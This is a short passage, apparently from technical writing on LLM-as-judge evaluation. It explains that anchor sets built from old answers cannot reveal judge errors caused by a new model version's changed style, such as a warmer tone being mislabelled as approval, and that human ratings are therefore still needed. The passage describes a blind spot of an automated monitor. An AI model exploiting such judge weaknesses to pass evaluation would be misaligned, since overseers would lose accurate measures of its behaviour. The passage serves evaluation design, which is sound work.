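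Because the anchors are old answers, the tester can't use them to detect judging errors caused by a change in the monitored model's style. For example, the judge may mislabel a warmer tone as approval. The tester therefore still needs people to rate some answers from each new version.
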